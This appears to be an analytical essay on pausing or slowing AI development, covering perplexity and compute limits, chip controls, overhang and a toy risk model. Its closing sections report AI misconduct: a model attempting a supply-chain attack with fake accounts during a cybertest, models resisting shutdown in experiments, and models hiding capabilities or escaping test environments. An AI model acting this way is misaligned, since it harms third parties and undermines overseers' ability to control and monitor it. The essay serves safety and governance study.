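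overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

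This is the measure for the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed. Pachocki's example of what developers might need before crossing one of these limits is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

One clear advantage of perplexity over a count of operations is that a company's score improves when it discovers a better pretraining method, even if it buys no more chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

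Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but sees serious problems with using it as a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

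Kaplan also argues that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could easily game the limit. They could make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of how companies usually cheat on tests, for instance by stopping pretraining early and making up the lost performance later.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token with a probability of 1/4, and another divides it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their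 perplexities per token are 4 and 2. Companies could solve this by using the same secret text and measuring loss per character. Loss also misses the effects of reinforcement learning, which is a deeper problem.

Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than they may seem, since Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan offers to help develop shared measures. The obvious addition is to test what finished models can do, but Kinniment and colleagues say that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. These tests also come after training, so a dangerous model would already exist by the time it was tested.

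Perplexity is better suited to an arrangement between companies that share information than to a treaty between rivals. Foreign inspectors can see a data centre and count its chips, but to measure a model's perplexity they would need access to the model, and the people running a secret project would not give them that access.

Slowing AI development without halting it requires a different tool. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, and auditors would check the totals. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing power goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

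Somebody would still have to decide which jobs make AI more capable. A company could describe an experiment as safety research even if it expected a better product, as critics say happened with training on human feedback. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that no definition can perfectly separate safety research from capabilities research. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A broad definition makes evasion harder, but it could discourage useful safety research that resembles product development.

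### Is control through chips another technological fix?

Restricting AI is the main alternative to a technical solution, yet it also needs a lot of technology. Chip controls appeal to people for a reason Weinberg would have recognised, which is that persuading every AI developer in the world to stop would be nearly impossible, but inspectors at a few factories could affect all of them. Like the fixes Weinberg called "metastable", chip controls work only until something disturbs the conditions they depend on, such as a much more efficient algorithm or a new source of chips.

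In *Governance fix?* (2024), the political scientist Inga Ulnicane described a related problem in early international efforts by the G7, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Summit to govern generative AI. These efforts mostly treated governance as risk management, paid little attention to what the technology should be for, and gave the public a small role. She called this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix" and recommended wide public participation instead.

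The term partly fits the draft agreement. Two governments would control the Executive Council, the results of the Technical Body's tests on new models would be secret by default, and voters would have no direct say in what research to forbid or how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues can reply that the draft is meant to prevent extinction, and that nuclear inspectors do not hold public consultations either. But people would have to give up possible medicines and income for many years during a halt, and they are more likely to accept this if they have had a part in the decision.

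The charge of solutionism is less convincing. Scher and colleagues start from a political decision not to build something, then choose tools to carry it out, which is close to the order Selbst and colleagues recommended. The charge would fit if they expected better chips to produce the political agreement.

Engineers can estimate what a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might do, but they cannot settle several of the hardest questions in the draft, such as how much danger is worth accepting for the model's benefits. A register of chips would not resolve whether countries outside the council should obey rules they did not write. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty, so the draft suggests a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections. Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could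 abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this, but consider it less dangerous than leaving a few people in control of superintelligence.

Enforcement depends even more on political decisions. Secure chips might one day let the Executive Council switch off a data centre remotely, but someone would still have to decide to do it. In MIRI's summary of the draft, enforcement starts with questions that a country has five days to answer. It can escalate to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Better monitoring would reduce the chance of attacking the wrong facility, but leaders would still have to decide whether to risk war with a nuclear power. A country could also withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, and the others would have to make sure it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

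Even a simple inspection can fail for political reasons. The Executive Council would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes blocking harder, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it. Yet no country requested one in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997.

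## Does restricting AI without solving alignment only postpone the danger?

Suppose inspectors could reliably find large training runs, and the leading countries enforced a halt. Defenders of alignment research would still have a reply to the charge of solutionism, which rests on three premises:

1. The knowledge and chips that people need to build powerful AI will still exist during the halt.
2. Every halt can end, whether governments repeal it, withdraw from it or secretly break it.
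3. On the day it ends, the danger will be as great as before unless safety research has advanced.

If these claims are true, restricting AI without solving alignment only postpones the danger. People who argue this way haven't fallen into the solutionism trap, because their argument begins by considering a halt. It also isn't an argument against a halt, since researchers may badly need the time.

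### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is weaker for chips, because they wear out and governments could halt their production or destroy them. When a sceptic asked MIRI how a long halt could hold if someone cheated, one of its researchers answered that if the world got rid of advanced AI chips completely, dangerous projects would take a long time and be very easy to detect. Getting rid of the chips would also end most of the useful things people do with AI today.

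Knowledge is harder to get rid of, though some of it does fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a long enough break in designing nuclear weapons could partly "uninvent" them, because designers rely on skills they never write down. But AI researchers have published a great deal, and thousands of people have copies of capable models.

Knowledge could also grow during a halt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers a rogue project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that has stopped. He estimates that the rogue project would catch up in a little over two years if better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. A project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about four and a half years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year,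 as a more recent estimate suggests, these periods shrink to about 15 months and two and a half years. Carlsmith expects slower progress during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

The second premise is true, but "can end" covers a wide range of probabilities. A halt with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. Even with a yearly chance of only 0.5%, a halt has a 39% chance of failing within a century. Anyone who relies on a permanent ban is expecting institutions to be more dependable than almost any have been.

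Countries may have less reason to break a halt than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It should race if its rival is racing, but if its rival is holding back, starting a race would raise its own chance of extinction by 40 percentage points. As in Grace's model, the country does best by doing what its rival does. Carlsmith adds that a leader who does not believe in the danger may race anyway.

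Restrictions on AI protect people only while they are enforced, and alignment has a similar limit. A method for aligning superintelligence would protect people only as long as everyone who builds a superintelligence uses the method, and a later government could stop requiring it. Without lasting governance, alignment would therefore also postpone part of the danger rather than remove it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Things other than safety research can change during a halt, and some of those changes would increase the danger.

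### A toy model of a halt

A simple model shows how much depends on what happens during the halt. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if nobody makes any further progress on safety before someone builds superintelligence. Let *s* be the years of safety progress that researchers make before then, and *h* the years of progress it takes to halve the risk. The risk when someone builds superintelligence is

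*r*₀ × 2^(−*s*/*h*)

With *r*₀ at 40% and *h* at 10 years, a ten-year halt leaves a risk of 20% if safety research keeps its present pace, 28% if it slows to half that pace, and 40% if it stops.

The model needs two complications. One is overhang, the chips, algorithms or data that accumulate during a halt and could make progress sudden once it ends. Suppose, for simplicity, that this makes the remaining risk a quarter larger no matter when the halt ends. The other is that the halt may break. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this at the end of each year, and that somebody then builds superintelligence with whatever safety progress researchers have made by then.

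| Safety research during the halt | Halt lasts ten years | With overhang | With overhang and a 5% yearly chance of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Half pace | 28% | 35% | 38% |
| None | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Without a halt, the risk is 40%. If safety research continues at full pace during a halt, the halt is clearly worthwhile even with both complications. If the research continues at half pace, the complications cancel nearly all of the halt's benefit. If the research stops, the halt does harm.

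The model leaves out several important factors, including anything besides research that might make superintelligence safer. But it helps show what people disagree about. Some expect safety research to stall during a halt, while others expect a large overhang.

### Would safety research stall?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would harm alignment research because the field advances by trying methods on real models and finding out where they fail. She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers did theory, philosophy and small experiments with simple learning systems because they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on.

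Belrose considered the results poor and possibly worse than nothing. She thought researchers had spread misleading ideas, such as an analogy between AI training and biological evolution, and the belief that AIs would rigidly maximise some goal. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody had the evidence to refute it. Her view is close to the bottom row of the toy model.

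MIRI's history gives her some support, since it announced in 2020 that its research programme had largely failed. But researchers would enter a halt today with models they didn't have in 2019, which write software, work in teams and sometimes deceive people. Researchers understand very little of what goes on inside these models, and could probably study them for years before running short of useful experiments.

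Belrose's argument gets stronger as a halt goes on. Some failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist, and researchers could not study those failures without building such models. A reasonable guess is that research would continue at close to its present pace for the first few years and then slow. This would make the early years of a halt the most valuable, as Carlsmith also believes.

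A pause can also speed up safety research by freeing people and chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources to safety. This benefit is less certain in a long halt, because AI companies pay for much of the research and might have less money to spend.

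Some of Belrose's critics defended a national pause as a stop-gap until countries could agree on stronger rules. Belrose, who also opposed a global pause, answered that they could not assume a temporary pause would lead to a global one and had to consider what would happen if it did not. A reader of her guest post on LessWrong replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who admits a significant risk from AI has already met most of the burden of proof for restricting it. This is a good reason to be cautious, but it does not show that a pause would make anyone safer.

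Carlsmith is more hopeful than Belrose about what researchers could do with the extra time, mainly because he expects AI to do much of the research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If AI systems could make ten years of safety progress in one year, a one-year halt would cut the risk in the toy model from 40% to 20%, as much as a ten-year halt at today's pace of research. It would then be better to wait until AI systems are good at this research before halting. But people would have to trust those systems, and an AI that can do alignment research ten times as fast may be close to the level at which it becomes dangerous. Switching off all advanced AI during the halt would be safer in this respect, but researchers would lose its help.

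### How large would the overhang be?

Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, raised the problem of overhang in his reply to Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI. He thought that a future misaligned AI could take over more easily as computing power and algorithms improve, and compared this to the saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He also thought that restrictions would mostly bind companies with safety teams and miss those that deny they are building anything dangerous. Finally, he had limited time and thought he could do more good by working on alignment.

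The size of the overhang depends on what a restriction stops. A restriction might ban training better models but allow research on better algorithms. If algorithms then improve sixfold a year, a company could get 36 times as much from the same chips after two years. If the halt slows algorithmic progress to a doubling each year, the gain is only fourfold. A company that also kept buying chips could make a much bigger jump.

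*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some kind of overhang. OpenAI's proposed limit on how well models predict text would leave unused algorithms, which someone could leak or steal. A cap on computing power for AI research would leave chips that a company could switch back to research. If companies had to wait before using a new model in their own research, they would accumulate models better than the ones they were using.

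Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down. They point out that an overhang does harm on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that the overhang may never be released if governments lift the limit gradually. They would also restrict research on algorithms, which is the hardest part of a halt to verify.

A sudden jump is dangerous because developers learn from their mistakes with weaker models. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which earlier steam engines had not needed because they pumped water. Cugnot is said to have crashed into a wall. Methods that align one generation of AI might likewise fail on the next for reasons that nobody had met before. A commenter objected that developers will train many intermediate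 models on the way to superintelligence, so they need not get everything right on the first try. The objection is fair, but it assumes small steps, and an overhang would remove some of them.

Shah's objection is therefore strong against a halt that stops only large training runs and then ends all at once, but much weaker against one that also limits chips and research and lets companies resume in stages.

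### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the actual effect is slightly larger.

The figure is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their algorithms, preparing data and running smaller experiments with help from existing models, and the run will benefit from that work when it starts in January. Other companies are also continuing their work in the meantime.

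The AI Futures Project expects more from waiting periods like Anthropic's 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The table shows its median estimates, which assume that the waiting period applies to each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
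| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect adds up over successive AI models but remains modest, because during each wait the company keeps working with a model that is only slightly worse.

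All these figures come from one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. A delay in capabilities is also not quite the same as *s* in the toy model. If research continued at its usual pace for three extra days, the risk would fall by about 0.02 percentage points. But Anthropic has also moved researchers to safety work, so it may make more than three days' worth of safety progress in that time.

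In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

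The group had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group also argues that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advances to steal.

### When postponement is worth having anyway

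Like Weinberg's technological fixes, a halt could give society time to change, even if alignment researchers learned nothing from it.

The simplest benefit of delay is that people live longer. If superintelligence has a 40% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, delaying it by ten years gives eight billion people a combined 32 billion more expected years of life, even if the risk never falls. Doctors likewise value treatments that prolong life, even though every patient eventually dies. The drawback is that people would have to wait ten more years for whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

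Institutions may also improve during a halt. The 1,386 employees who have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) want the option to buy time, partly so that governments and companies can develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Countries could use that time to build the monitoring they lack, decide who may develop superintelligence, and protect hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks. In the toy model, if these changes cut the remaining risk by a quarter, the 50% in the bottom row would fall to 37.5%. A halt with no safety research would then be slightly better than no halt.

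Extra time matters most if alignment is easy but slow, and developers would otherwise skip it to keep up with their rivals. In that case, a rule that makes everyone wait removes the danger directly. The steam engine essay treats such a rush as one of two ways people could die even if alignment is fairly easy.

Institutions can also get worse while AI is restricted, so the extra time helps only if people use it. An agreement may lose support if years pass without an accident, or leaders who never believed in it may become responsible for it.

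Yudkowsky and Soares would use the delay to make people smart enough to solve alignment, but Carlsmith doubts that it would be long enough. Enhancing biological brains would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would have to grow up or recover before they could start on alignment. Running human minds on computers might eventually be faster, but he thinks scientists are still far from being able to do it. He also notes that enhanced people might seek power for themselves.

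### The case for pursuing both

Carlsmith argues for combining restraint with technical safety work. He reasons that safety progress takes time, and that if developers do not have enough time at each stage, they will build something they cannot control. He says that people who oppose all restraint, but admit that it might be necessary for survival, in effect plan to die in the cases where it is necessary.

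He is fairly pessimistic about the chances of domestic regulation, but less so than about international agreements. Before taking a dangerous step, a company would have to show a regulator why the step was safe, in at least as much detail as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Companies could keep competing, and the regulator would not need to build any AI itself.

International restraint is harder, and one reason Carlsmith gives is that it is difficult to verify when a country can safely resume development. Suppose the United States tells an international body that it has found a safe way to build the next model. Inspectors cannot judge this without learning how the model works, and some of them may come from China or secretly work for it. A leak could help hidden projects and so shorten the time a halt can hold. The United States may therefore prefer to keep the method secret,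 but then nobody else can approve it. A permanent halt would avoid this difficulty, but Carlsmith thinks countries would be less willing to join one.

He guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. This is his main reason for continuing technical work, since researchers need to have learned something by the time a halt ends.

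Carlsmith would also rather treat a halt as a set of rules that apply again at every new level of capability, with conditions that companies can meet, than as a single pause that eventually collapses. If hidden projects were catching up, the coalition could relax its standards, because waiting would have become more dangerous. Under this arrangement, the danger might never return in full on a single day, as the third premise assumes it will.

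He disagrees with people who want the field to give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. They would be right if humanity could survive only with a decades-long ban, but he sees no good reason to be confident of that. Technical work could help if there is no halt, a short halt, or a long halt that breaks down. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that it will not be an option in practice because restraint will be too leaky.

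Someone who is content to live without superintelligence doesn't have to accept the first claim. The second is harder to dismiss, because advocates of a halt acknowledge the same difficulty with hidden research. But it supports only doing some alignment research and doesn't show how much. A funder who believes that a halt is unlikely but would be extremely valuable could reasonably put most new money into campaigning for one.

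### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, many of those who died during a halt would have lived much longer without one. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed this trade-off for people alive today. Carlsmith reports that he concluded even a perfectly enforced slowdown would generally be good for them only if it was fairly short, perhaps a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk is falling.

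The toy model shows how sensitive such results are to the person's risk of death and the pace of safety research. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end ordinary death, and a person wants only the best chance of living to see it. If safety research goes at full pace and the halt is certain to hold, the best delay is about 20 years for someone with a 0.75% yearly risk of death, the figure Carlsmith uses. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5%, the best delay is about six years, and waiting that long raises the person's chances only from 60% to 63%. If research goes at half pace, someone with a 2.5% yearly risk should not want any delay.

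Carlsmith considers it a glaring omission to leave out future generations, whose interests favour a longer wait. For them, the main drawback of waiting is that another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy civilisation before superintelligence could help prevent it. He puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year. In the toy model, the first year of a halt lowers the risk from AI by far more, about 2.7 percentage points. But if the risk from AI starts at 1% instead of 40%, the first year lowers it by only 0.07 points, which is less than the risk of another disaster, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of restraint who would insist on it however low the risk from AI was, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety.

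Delay can also create political risks. A body strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could abuse its power, and democracies might lose their lead over authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit these trade-offs. He worries most about plans in which one country uses military superiority to force the rest to halt.

### Is the danger real?

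Everything in the toy model scales with the starting risk, which nobody can measure. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about how current AI models behave without restrictions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers gave the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

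The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the model submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation to test whether the model had merely mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These problems were especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. The paper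 warns that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor and could complicate the study of bad behaviour in simulated tests.

The incident shows that a capable model can ignore limits while pursuing an ordinary task, and that recognizing an action as harmful does not always stop the model from taking it. The incident was far from a takeover, since the model was trying to do what its testers had asked, and nothing suggests that it was seeking power or would have resisted being switched off.

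Many arguments for extinction risk depend on the possibility that people could not shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. The usual explanation is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can then do more to achieve that goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would badly set back most goals. The argument therefore also has to assume that the AI cares little about people or cares much more about something else.

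Shutdown experiments do not settle the matter either. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction". Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly what to do, or why the shutdown was happening.

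Thorstad points out that no catastrophe was at stake in the maths experiment, and that a model with a task to finish may have thought it was supposed to continue. He also criticises two mathematical arguments. In one, Elliott Thornley concludes that an agent will resist shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. Thorstad objects that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. If the agent learns that people are alarmed, it has reason to think that continuing would be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop.

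The other argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that would have scored perfectly in training. In a new situation, many of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

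These good criticisms of particular arguments show that the case for danger is incomplete, but they don't show that the danger is small. Much of Thorstad's reply relies on agents that care at least moderately about what people want. Alignment research tries to produce such agents, so this part of the reply assumes that the research has partly succeeded. Thorstad can answer that a little success may be enough. He compares AI to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. The AISI incident makes this less reassuring, because the model attacked even though it could identify whom it would harm. But nobody knows how a superintelligence would respond to an urgent order to stop, and results from a maths exercise or a hacking test are weak evidence either way.

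Thorstad also warns that an exaggerated fear can lead to remedies that make AI systems perform worse. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In one example, an agent collecting coins on a small grid normally has two moves, but pressing a button delays its shutdown by three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while the specially trained agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect afterwards. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax".

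Cullen and colleagues know about this loss. In their example, it arises because the ordinary agent collects more coins by delaying its own shutdown, which is the behaviour they wanted to prevent. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a more powerful agent would be to delay its shutdown against people's wishes. A halt would sacrifice far more than a few coins, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the same uncertain likelihood.
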